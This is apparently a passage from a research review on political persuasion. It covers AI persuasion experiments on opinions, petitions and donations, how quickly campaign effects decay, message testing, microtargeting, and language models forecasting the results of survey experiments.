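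The sex of the voice made no overall difference. *The Sound of Persuasion* reports that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clash with stereotypes about women, though this came from an exploratory analysis of smaller groups. Participants changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women changed theirs more than men did.

AI can therefore persuade people in live spoken conversation. The study had no human callers, so it can't show whether AI keeps its advantage over people when both speak. The participants had also agreed to take part and knew they would be talking to an AI, so these calls were quite different from an unexpected call from a campaign.

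### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether AI can change what people do as well as what they think, using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

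Conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People also gave about eight pence more to the organisation behind the petition. When they could click a button up to 100 times to raise more money, they clicked about two more times, and this effect depended largely on one petition about child poverty.

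AI conversations changed both opinions and behaviour on average, but how much a version of the AI changed opinions was only weakly related to how many signatures it produced. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. How much participants said they had learned correlated closely with the changes in opinion but not with the signatures.

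These correlations are imprecise because each compares only a few averages. Their 95 percent confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship could exist. The choice of strategy also made less difference to signatures than to opinions. The weakest strategy raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, and the strongest, which combined all the others, raised it by 23.7. With effects this similar, chance can easily change how the strategies rank.

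The contrast in learning appeared in both experiments, so it is stronger evidence that changing people's minds and getting them to act depend on different things.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also tested whether AI's lead over people extends to behaviour. Participants talked about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to it. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

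The sums were small, as Linch points out, and participants had only just received the money. The firm's actual donors had given an average of about £36, and people can lose far more by taking the actions that bring someone power, such as joining a strike or defying an order.

### Polite answers and willing volunteers

Participants who have just spent ten minutes with a persuader may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. In the election experiments of Lin and colleagues, people knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Those who had a neutral chat felt no pressure to give the hoped-for answer, so comparing the groups doesn't remove the problem.

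Several results suggest that politeness isn't the main explanation. Part of the effect on opinions remained months later, when people had less reason to please anyone. Giving up money or an email address also takes more commitment than moving a slider, though some people may do even that to be agreeable. Demand effects are a particularly poor explanation for why AI was more persuasive than humans, because both groups had just talked to a persuader and the researchers hadn't told them whether it was a person.

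The other concern is who takes part. Most of these studies used Prolific, whose members choose to answer surveys regularly. In the contest between AI and human experts, many participants came back for several conversations, and a screening test removed people who didn't engage. AI's lead appeared in participants' first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so it probably doesn't depend on one unusual kind of participant. But everyone in these subgroups had agreed to have the conversation. People who would refuse might be harder to persuade, and a campaign that wants a majority may need some of them.

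The choice of issues probably made the effects larger too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues began with policies that had moderate public support, so that opinion could move in either direction, and the debaters picked the ones they thought they could argue best. Few people base their identity on such policies. When people have already chosen a side, the effect of one conversation may be closer to the two or three points by which AI moved support for Harris or Trump.

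## How long persuasion lasts

Most of the effect of a persuasive message usually disappears within days or weeks, although a small part can last for months. This fading matters less to someone who only needs a signature or a donation on the spot than to a candidate who wins people over in June, who gains nothing if they have all changed back by the November election.

### Campaign effects that disappeared

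The Texas advertising experiment, early in Governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign, shows how quickly a gain can disappear. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, randomly varied the timing and amount of about $2 million of television and radio advertising and tracked opinion with brief telephone interviews.

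Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the advertisements aired, according to the research network J-PAL. A week later, the effect was almost zero (−0.17 points). Five points of the Texas electorate is about 700,000 people, and the heaviest advertising schedule cost around $3 million a week, so Perry paid less than $5 for each person won over. But he would have had to pay again every week to keep them, or about $30 million over ten weeks.

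Kalla and Broockman found the same pattern in three other general elections. The table gives the gain in support in percentage points:

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Ohio Senate seat, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
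| Washington state legislature, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

None of the later estimates is precise. For the mailings, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −5 to 3, so the whole effect could have survived. The four studies are more convincing when averaged, with more weight on the more precise ones. The average effect is about four points at first and −0.1 points later, and the interval for the later effect runs from about −2 to 2. At least half of the early effect had probably disappeared, and perhaps all of it.

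The 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where party labels could not draw voters back to their original choice, may be an exception. Canvassers had gained 11 points a week after their visits, and the estimated gain was still about nine points in the last week of the campaign, more than a month later, though the later estimate is too noisy to distinguish from zero.

### How quickly advertising wears off

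The Texas experiment compared whole weeks, so it can't show whether an advertisement's effect lasts one day or six. To measure shorter periods, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, matched each survey interview with the advertisements that had run in the person's area up to that day. They used about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign and 3,002 from the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House in parts of five states.

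In 2000, seeing an advertisement on the day of the interview affected a person's preference 38 times as much as seeing one in the previous six weeks. The advertisements had no detectable effect on people who never watched television news, who had probably seen few of them. Other campaign activity in the same places is therefore less likely to explain the result.

Hill and colleagues estimate that a presidential advertisement lost half its effect in about four days. About 5 to 10 percent of the effect remained after six weeks, so the loss was fast for the first few days and then much slower. If the effect had kept halving every four days, less than a thousandth would have remained after six weeks.

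The estimated half-life depends on the curve researchers fit to the data. A curve with a constant rate of loss gives 11 days, while one that allows a steep early drop gives two days. Hill and colleagues prefer the second curve because it fits slightly better and agrees with the result of a simpler analysis that assumed no particular curve.

In the 2006 races, advertisements had a larger effect at first, but half of it faded within a day or two and none was detectable after about five days. But few of these candidates advertised early, so the data can't rule out a small lasting effect.

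Opinions this brief can still decide elections. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with county voting records from 2000 and found that advertisements shown the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as those from the previous six weeks. Many voters apparently acted on a preference they would not have held two weeks later.

This seems to conflict with Kalla and Broockman's finding that contact late in a general election does almost nothing. The amount of contact may explain part of the difference. Hill and colleagues estimate that George W. Bush gained 0.64 percentage points from his advertising lead in the last week, when the average household in contested states saw 25 of his advertisements a day and 20 of Al Gore's. That lead adds up to 35 extra viewings over the week, so the effect of one more viewing would be far too small for a field experiment to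 detect. The estimates also don't come from random assignment, and campaigns tend to advertise, canvass and make phone calls in the same places at the same time. Hill and colleagues adjusted for this, but canvassing may still account for some of the apparent effect.

If Hill and colleagues are right about the smaller races, candidates in them must keep advertising to hold on to the votes it wins. Meg Whitman spent $140 million on her 2010 campaign for governor of California, and her opponent, Jerry Brown, spent $25 million. Most of her advertising ran in the summer and kept her ahead until mid-September, but she fell behind once Brown began to spend, and lost badly. She may have lost for other reasons too. In a 2006 House race in Ohio, by contrast, Deborah Pryce had a large advertising lead in the final week and won by less than one percentage point. Hill and colleagues estimate that her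 advertising lead was worth about two points.

### Why effects fade

Some of the decay may be demand effects wearing off, because people feel less pressure to please the researchers a month later. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* discusses this possibility alongside forgetting. Demand effects can't explain all of the decay, though, because Hill and colleagues found a similar decay in actual votes, which people don't cast to please researchers.

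Whether forgetting matters depends on how people form opinions. In Zaller's model, they form them from whatever considerations come to mind, so an argument stops affecting their opinions once they no longer think of it. Psychologists also describe a second process, called online processing, in which people judge each piece of information as it arrives, update their overall opinion and remember that opinion. A voter who likes a candidate's plan for schools may think better of him long after she has forgotten the plan.

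Milton Lodge and colleagues found evidence of such running scores in the laboratory. Participants read the positions of invented candidates in one sitting and rated the candidates later. The ratings reflected all the positions, including ones that participants could no longer recall. But when Mitchell spread the positions over several weeks, as a real campaign would, the most recent one dominated the ratings. Hill and colleagues conclude that most people rely on memory when they respond to campaigns, while a minority keep a running score. This mix would produce a large effect that fades quickly and a small one that lasts.

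Thinking hard about a message seems to make its effect last longer. Chong and Druckman gave people strong arguments about urban growth and found that most of the change in opinion had disappeared 21 days later, except in a small group who scored highest on a test of how inclined people are to think carefully about arguments.

Psychologists in earlier decades tried to produce lasting change by repeating the message, having someone with a gruff, stern voice deliver it, telling participants that their peers found it convincing, or making them write out their reactions. These methods often worked, but a television campaign can't make viewers write out their reactions. A conversation comes closer to doing that because the other person has to answer.

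Effects can also disappear without anyone forgetting the message, for example when the comparison group catches up. If a canvasser's message about drug prices raises support by five points in June, and the news raises support among everyone else by five points by October, the measured effect falls to zero even though nobody the canvasser persuaded has changed back. Rival messages can also erase the effect by changing the minds of people the canvasser persuaded. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to check whether support fell in the canvassed group or rose in the comparison group.

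A persuader would respond differently depending on why the effect faded. Repeating a message may help people who have forgotten it, but it does little against an opponent with a better reply. If the effect faded because the comparison group caught up, the persuader only told people early what they would have learned anyway.

### Messages that lasted longer

Some door-to-door conversations have had lasting effects. In a 2016 field experiment, Broockman and Kalla found that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Canvassers encouraged voters to recall times when others had judged them for being different. The pair's further experiments, published in 2020, found that listening without judgment and exchanging personal stories could also change attitudes for months. The same researchers found that ordinary canvassing for candidates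 has no lasting effect, so the difference probably comes from the conversations or the subject rather than from how they measured opinion.

The listening itself may not matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a later study in which adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. The explanation may instead be that voters who connect the subject with their own lives do more of the thinking themselves.

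The effects of written arguments can last too. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that five newspaper opinion pieces moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or about eight points out of 100. The effects were still there a month later. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the effect had gone after ten days, but little more disappeared during the rest of the month.

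Baum and colleagues ran three experiments with news from Fox, a conservative channel, and MSNBC, a liberal one. In the first, some participants read a Fox article against legalizing marijuana, and a comparison group read about grocery shopping. The Fox article made opinions more conservative by about 0.14 standard deviations, at the edge of statistical significance. Two weeks later, the estimate was 0.22. An MSNBC article supporting legalization had no detectable effect at any point. After the first week, however, participants could choose another article to read, so the later results may not reflect the first article alone.

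The other two experiments had no second article. Participants read or watched news about breaking up large technology companies, then picked which of nine companies the government should break up. The table shows the change in the number they picked, relative to people who saw material about food:

| News | Immediately | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC articles, for breakups | 0.17 more | 0.24 more |
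| MSNBC video, for breakups | 0.49 more | 0.23 more |
| Fox articles, against breakups | 0.21 fewer | about the same |
| Fox video, against breakups | 0.31 fewer | 0.11 fewer |

After a week, only two of the four effects, both MSNBC ones, were statistically significant, and none was significant on a broader measure of attitudes to technology companies. Only 38 percent of participants returned for the second survey in one experiment and 54 percent in the other. These results show that a single article or video can have an effect a week later, but they are too uneven to predict which ones will.

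### Follow-ups of AI conversations

The first well-known result on AI persuasion suggested that its effects last unusually long. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still there two months later.

Later experiments on politics found more decay. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect on policy opinions remained after one month. In the experiments Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 presidential election, about a third of the effect remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai. The original effect was two or three points, so a point or less remained.

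The results for conspiracy theories may differ from those for policies because people seldom hear a new argument for a particular theory but keep hearing arguments for and against a tax in the news. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different models, participants and questions.

One small experiment appears to show an effect that grew over time. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. The participants then discussed some of the actions with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale, and to 6.81 two weeks later.

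The further drop of 0.17 is weak evidence of growth, because ratings of actions that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot fell by the same amount over those two weeks. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so its effect could be confused with the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the middle when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. Only 47 people took part in the follow-up, so the experiment is much better evidence that some effect lasted two weeks than of how large it was.

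The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In September 2026, the researchers contacted their participants again, and 2,782 gave their opinions on the policies they had discussed five to ten months earlier (median ten months).

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation (points out of 100) | Effect at the follow-up | 95 percent confidence interval at the follow-up | Share kept |
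|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

AI was still more persuasive than people, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. A two-point difference ten months after one short conversation is surprisingly durable, but it is too small for a persuader who needed the original 13 points.

The researchers had some reason to expect AI's effects to fade faster than those of human persuaders. AI's long, rapid messages may leave less time to think of counterarguments, and opinions adopted without much thought tend not to last. The follow-up found no sign of faster fading, but its estimates are too uncertain to show that AI's effects last longer. The interval for AI runs from 3 to 26 percent of the original effect, and human persuaders could also have kept as much as a quarter of theirs.

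The researchers did not register this analysis in advance, although they had registered the main experiments, and some participants did not return. But people who had talked with AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with a person, and AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for the missing participants.

The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the conversations about Save the Children, when participants received another £1 and chose how much to give. Those who had talked with AI gave an estimated 1.4 pence more than those who had talked with canvassers, compared with nearly 15 pence more the first time, and the interval ran from 2.2 pence less to 5 pence more. The charity still had the money from the first round, so a persuader who can get people to act at once keeps the benefit even if their enthusiasm fades.

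### Fast at first, then slow

AI's effect seems to fade in the same way as the effect of presidential advertisements, only over months instead of days. Suppose people lose the same proportion of it every month, and call the share they keep each month *m*. After ten months, 14 percent is left, so:

m¹⁰ = 0.14, which gives m = 0.14^(1/10) ≈ 0.82

If an effect of 12.9 points shrank to 1.9 over ten months at a constant rate, people would keep 82 percent of the remaining effect each month. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that only about 40 percent was left after the first month. If people went on keeping 40 percent every month, the effect after ten months would be 12.9 × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.001 points.

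Neither constant rate fits both results. In one curve that fits both, the effect falls by 60 percent in the first month and then by about 11 percent of the remainder in each later month, which leaves about 14 percent after ten months (0.40 × 0.89⁹ ≈ 0.14).

The comparison is only suggestive, because the two figures come from studies that used different models and issues, and some participants in the longer follow-up had waited only five months. But the uncertainty in the ten-month result does not remove the conflict. Even if only 3 percent of the AI's effect remained after ten months, a constant rate of decay would mean that about 71 percent was retained each month, far above 40 percent.

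Two follow-ups are too few to show whether the remaining effect will last. It might keep shrinking by 11 percent a month, which would leave about 0.6 points after another ten months. Or a small group may have changed their minds for good, and the effect would stay near 1.9 points. That would fit Hill and colleagues' idea that a minority of people store their new opinion while the rest soon lose it. Contacting the same participants again in the summer of 2027 could help show which is right.

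### Does repetition add up?

A persuader could try to make up for the decay by talking to people again. Suppose an AI has a conversation with the same person every month, and each one adds 12.9 points regardless of what came before. If *r*₁ is the share of the effect left after one month, *r*₂ the share left after two, and so on, the total effect right after the twelfth conversation is:

12.9 × (1 + r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₁)

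The answer depends heavily on how the effects fade, and on whether they really add:

| Assumption | Right after the twelfth conversation (points) | One month later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Effects add, people keep 82% every month | 65 | 53 |
| Effects add, people keep 40% in the first month and 89% in each later month | 47 | 35 |
| Effects add, people keep 40% every month | 22 | 9 |
| Each conversation only restores the original effect | 13 | 5 |

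The larger totals can't be right for most audiences. Someone who starts at 60 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 40 points, and the people who are easiest to persuade will probably have moved after the first one or two conversations. By the sixth conversation, the AI may have run out of good arguments, or the person may have stopped replying. But someone who finds the AI helpful might trust it more each time.

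The last row describes a persuader who can maintain an effect but not build on it. Twelve monthly conversations would have no more effect on election day than one conversation the evening before. Repetition would still be useful to someone who doesn't know when they will need support, such as a ruler who fears a sudden crisis, but they would have to keep repeating the message.

*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* provides some evidence for this kind of maintenance. In the experiment, 2,588 people received either one message about climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart. Three messages did not persuade people more than one did. But a week later, 83 percent of the effect of three messages remained, compared with 32 percent for a single message. After eight weeks the advantage was gone, and only 6 to 8 percent of people were still persuaded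 in either case.

The effects of advertising in the 2000 presidential race may have built up a little more. Hill and colleagues estimate that about half of the effect on election day came from the final week's advertisements and half from what remained of the effects of the previous five weeks. They calculate that a candidate would gain 2.9 percentage points if people saw that candidate's advertisements twice a day for six weeks and the opponent's once a day. But their model adds up the surviving effects of each day's advertising, so the result can't confirm that the effects of repeated messages add up in this way. They suggest that a constant flow of messages, such as wartime propaganda, could sustain otherwise short-lived opinions for as long as it continues.

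Baum and colleagues tried to test whether effects accumulate by giving some participants in the marijuana experiment a second article a week after the first. They found no reliable sign that two articles did more than one, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference because dividing people among nine combinations of articles left at most 148 in each. The effect of two Fox articles could have been anywhere from nearly six times the effect of one to almost five times that effect in the opposite direction.

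They calculated that a simpler experiment with three groups would need 11,028 people to distinguish the effect of two Fox articles from that of one, even if the second article worked as well as the first. If the second article added only half as much, the experiment would need about 44,000. They concluded that most researchers can't afford such experiments.

The same test should be much easier with AI conversations, because their effects are larger. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 12.9-point effect is about 0.5 standard deviations, nearly four times the effect of the Fox article. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so about 800 people might be enough if the second conversation worked as well as the first, and about 3,200 if it worked half as well. Researchers would need to recruit more to allow for dropouts, but experiments on AI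 persuasion have already been larger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* calls for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

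## Whether anyone can predict which messages will work

Campaigns usually have several messages to choose from, and some change many more minds than others. Political professionals do little better than guessing when they predict which will work best, and a rule that seems to work in one election often fails in the next. Testing messages on a sample of voters works better, and language models can now forecast the results of some of these tests.

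### Professional judgment

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, collected 172 short messages that campaigners had used on 21 American political issues. They measured each message's effect in a survey experiment with 23,167 people. They then asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results, and both groups did barely better than chance.

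About 65 percent of the professionals had worked in politics for more than ten years, and 91 percent had helped write political messages, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue made their predictions noticeably better. But 72 percent were Democrats and only 11 percent Republicans, so the study is weaker evidence about Republican consultants.

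Two of the messages, both from the same group and in support of legalizing marijuana, show why the task is hard. One cited a poll in which 66 percent of Americans favoured legalization. The other argued that legalization would save the government money, which it could spend on testing rape kits and helping at-risk teenagers. There are plausible reasons to expect either to work better.

A forecaster can be wrong about how large effects are in general, about which message has the larger effect, or both. Suppose one message raises support by one point and another by three. Someone who predicts 11 and 13 points greatly overestimates both effects but ranks the messages correctly. Someone who predicts three points and one point is closer on size but would choose the wrong message.

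Members of the public greatly overestimated how easily other people change their minds, which made their predictions less accurate than the professionals'. Once Broockman and colleagues allowed for this, the professionals had no meaningful advantage. Their more realistic idea of how hard persuasion is doesn't help a campaign choose between two scripts.

The measured effects were uncertain. The experiment collected 67,215 answers, including some from the comparison group, so each message had at most about 390. Even a forecaster who knew every message's true effect would not have matched the measured effects exactly. Unless the scoring corrects for this uncertainty, it makes good forecasters look worse than they are and can hide part of their advantage over bad ones.

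In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford reports from an interview with Broockman that professionals also disagreed with one another, so they didn't seem to share a mistaken theory that someone could correct. A campaign that hired a different consultant might get different advice, but would have no reason to expect it to be better.

Experts have done better on other subjects. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' willingness to wear masks. Academics and professionals in behavioural science were more accurate than the public. The predictions correlated with the results, but every group overestimated the effects. Some of the experts' advantage may have come from expecting smaller effects, as it did in politics.

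### Theories of persuasion

If intuition is unreliable, a campaign might turn to general rules, such as that attacks work better than praise or that ordinary people make better messengers than politicians. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) tested many such rules on 617 video ads from 51 campaigns, all supporting Democrats or attacking Republicans. The campaigns had hired Swayable, an ad-testing company, to show the ads to more than 500,000 people in 146 survey experiments during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The study included every experiment that met its criteria, so campaigns couldn't make the results look better by hiding ads that failed.

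The researchers first had to find out whether some advertisements really were better than others, since measured effects vary by chance even when the true effects are identical. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of the measured effects is the variance of the true effects plus the variance due to chance. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and chance alone would produce 2.0, the standard deviation of the true effects is √(2.5² − 2.0²), or 1.5 points.

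The table shows their estimates for how likely people said they were to vote for the candidate, measured on a 100-point scale right after the video. The last column gives the range that would include the true effects of about two-thirds of advertisements if those effects followed a bell curve.

| Elections | Average effect (points) | Standard deviation of true effects | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|
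| 2018, Congress and state offices | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.9 to 3.7 |
| 2020, Congress and state offices | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.5 to 1.2 |

These differences are small in absolute terms but large relative to the average effect. Across the three sets of elections and two measures of opinion, the standard deviation was about half the average effect. An advertisement one standard deviation above average would therefore persuade about three times as many people as an advertisement one standard deviation below. The evidence is weakest for the 2020 races for Congress and state offices, where the data are also compatible with no true variation.

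Research assistants then rated the advertisements on features that academics or campaigners consider important, including the tone, the messenger, the emotions the advertisement appealed to, whether it gave facts about policy and how expensive it looked. Hewitt and colleagues found that features linked to larger effects in one set of elections usually weren't in another. There were 39 cases in which a feature could have shown a consistent and statistically significant pattern, and it did in only one. "Pushier" advertisements improved people's opinion of the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but they didn't consistently make people more likely to vote for the candidate. Pushiness was also one of the features that raters agreed about least, so a campaign would have trouble using this finding.

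Together, the main features explained at most about a third of the variation in effects within any one set of elections, and in some cases none of it. The advertisements also differed in many other ways, so these results can't show what would happen if a campaign changed only the tone of a particular script. But a campaign choosing between finished advertisements mainly needs to know which will do best, and these features were a poor guide to that.

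General rules may fail partly because the effect of an advertisement depends on what else voters have heard. If an opponent has just called a candidate inexperienced, an advertisement about the candidate's career may help more than one about health care. A month later, after the candidate has answered the attack and hospitals have started closing, the health care advertisement might be better. A campaign following a rule based on the first month's results would then choose the wrong one.

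General rules about persuasion are also unreliable outside elections. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in designing a message, such as whether to tell a story, emphasize gains or losses, or mention the other side's arguments. Some choices are better on average, but the differences are small, and each choice's effect varies considerably between messages. Someone writing a single message therefore can't count on the average advantage.

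Hewitt's doctoral thesis, *What's at stake in political messaging?* (2022), had reached a similar conclusion from policy and election messages. Some messages were many times more effective than others with the same aim, but none of the theories the thesis tested could reliably distinguish strong messages from weak ones.

### Testing instead of guessing

A campaign that can't predict the best message can try to find it by comparing several advertisements in a survey experiment and broadcasting the one with the best result, even if no one knows why it won. This has become common in American politics. One company, Swayable, tested advertisements in 20 of the 36 closest House races in 2022, up from six of 30 in 2018. But only 53 percent of the professionals Broockman and colleagues surveyed said they often used rigorous testing, according to *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade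 the Public?*, a blog post by Grow Progress, which sells such tests.

The winner's measured effect is usually too high. In this invented example, a campaign tests five advertisements:

| Advertisement | True effect (points) | Error in the test | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 1.5 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 2.0 | +0.2 | 2.2 |
| D | 2.5 | +1.2 | 3.7 |
| E | 3.0 | −0.9 | 2.1 |

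The errors average zero, so the test isn't biased for or against any one advertisement. But the campaign picks D because it has the highest measured effect, which is partly due to chance. The campaign expects 3.7 points and will get 2.5. That is still half a point more than the 2.0 it would average by choosing at random, though it has missed the best advertisement, E.

A campaign can correct for this overstatement if it knows roughly how much advertisements vary and how noisy the test is. When the true effects and the errors both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of an advertisement's true effect is:

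average effect + (measured effect − average effect) × t² ÷ (t² + e²)

Here *t* is the standard deviation of the true effects and *e* is the typical size of the test's random error. If the two are equal, only half of the winner's apparent lead is likely to be real.

In a presidential race, most of an advertisement's measured lead over the average may be luck. The 2020 presidential tests showed each advertisement to about 717 people. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points after adjusting for known traits such as party and age, each measured effect would have a standard error of about 0.93 points. The true effects had a standard deviation of only 0.34 points, so an advertisement that measured two points above average would probably be only about 0.23 points better. For half of the measured lead to be real, the campaign would need around 5,400 viewers per advertisement, which would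 cost about $13,500 at the $2.50 per person that Hewitt and colleagues use.

Retesting can also show that a message's early success may have been luck. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* tested messages meant to persuade people to follow public health advice early in the COVID-19 pandemic. One that appealed to reciprocity had done well in earlier tests, but when researchers retested it about two weeks later, it did not significantly outperform a standard message. Its earlier success may have been chance, but people's views of the pandemic may also have become more settled by then. It is hard to tell which from a single retest, and either would be a problem for a campaign that relied on the original result.

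### What testing is worth

To estimate how many votes testing can add, Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate race. They assumed that an average advertisement wins one vote for every $200 spent on showing it, that each new advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and that advertisements' effects vary as much, relative to the average, as they did in the Swayable experiments. The simulated campaign chose the advertisement that tested best, but the researchers counted votes using its true effect, so the estimates are not inflated when an advertisement tests better than it really is.

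| Total budget | Votes without testing | Extra votes from testing | Cost per vote with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | $152 |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | $124 |

The richer campaign has five times as much money but gains almost ten times as many extra votes. Finding a good advertisement costs the same whether the campaign then shows it a million times or ten million times, so a large campaign can afford to test more advertisements on more people. The best strategy in the simulations was to spend about 10 to 13 percent of the budget on testing. If rivals both test, some of the gains may cancel out, but a richer candidate would still have an advantage.

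The calculation relies on the untested assumption that advertisements keep their relative advantage outside the survey. Under this assumption, an advertisement that is 50 percent better than average right after people watch it also wins 50 percent more votes than average on election day. The assumption could fail if people forget the most striking advertisements fastest, or if viewers at home tend to ignore the advertisement that did best in the survey.

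Some evidence suggests that testing messages can help predict which will work. When Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed studies that had tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, the ones that did better the first time tended to do better again. Hewitt and colleagues also cite research by O'Keefe suggesting that the messages that change opinions most in surveys tend to change behaviour most. But in the AI petition experiments, the strategies that changed the most opinions did not reliably produce the most signatures, so a persuader who wants people to act should measure actions where possible.

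### Choosing the audience

Campaigns can also use experiments to choose whom to talk to. Working America, the canvassing organisation that worked with Kalla and Broockman in 2016, ran small experiments early in several races to find groups of voters its canvassers could persuade. It then sent canvassers to similar voters. According to Kalla and Broockman's *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than choosing voters from polls, experience and intuition would have, and 9.3 more in another state's Senate race.

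These gains are very large for general elections, where the average effect of a late conversation is close to zero. Some of the gain may have come from avoiding people whom the message would have put off. The figures may also be too high, as a winning advertisement's measured effect is, because an organisation that compares many groups will by chance find some that seem easy to persuade. The follow-up experiments help check for this error because they tested the chosen voters again, but there were only a few such experiments.

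Many campaigns hope to go further and send each group a different message. This helps only if people differ in which message works best for them. Suppose an electorate consists of equal numbers of young and old voters, and a campaign has two messages:

| Situation | Message | Effect on young voters (points) | Effect on old voters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups prefer different messages | A | 4 | 1 |
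| | B | 2 | 3 |
| Groups prefer the same message | A | 4 | 3 |
| | B | 2 | 1 |

In the first situation, sending either message to everyone gains 2.5 points, while sending A to the young and B to the old gains 3.5. In the second, the campaign should send A to everyone, and targeting adds nothing. Coppock found that different groups usually move in the same direction by similar amounts, which suggests that the second situation is more common.

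In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested whether they could predict which message would best persuade each person. They measured how a set of messages affected different kinds of people, then used machine learning to choose a message for each new participant. They compared this with sending everyone the message that did best overall and with choosing messages at random. When all the messages were about the same policy, targeting was about 70 percent more persuasive on average than the alternatives. But most of this advantage came from one of the two policies they studied, and using more than one characteristic of each person did not detectably help. The advantage was smaller when they used targeting to choose which policy to talk about.

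A campaign may therefore gain from targeting without a detailed psychological profile of every voter, but the gain is unreliable. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concludes from earlier research that targeted messages are rarely more effective than the single best message sent to everyone. Hewitt's thesis found mixed results across issues for moral reframing, a popular method that adapts a message to the values of a particular group. In a study of personalised advertisements that Stafford reanalysed, the choice of advertisement made far more difference than personalisation did.

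Most campaigns would probably gain more from finding a better message for everyone than from adapting a mediocre one to each voter. This is also consistent with the finding that language models became slightly more persuasive when given personal information about the people they were trying to persuade. Knowing a great deal about someone may not help much if the same argument works about as well on their neighbours.

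### Forecasts by language models

If a language model could predict how people would respond, a persuader could compare thousands of messages without paying anyone to read them. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4. They gave it a description of an imaginary American, a message from a real experiment and the survey questions, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many imaginary people, with and without the message, and took the difference between the average answers as the model's forecast of the message's effect.

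Researchers used an OpenAI model to forecast 476 effects from 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters. This accuracy didn't come only from published results in the training data, because the correlation was similarly high for experiments that had not been published when OpenAI trained the model.

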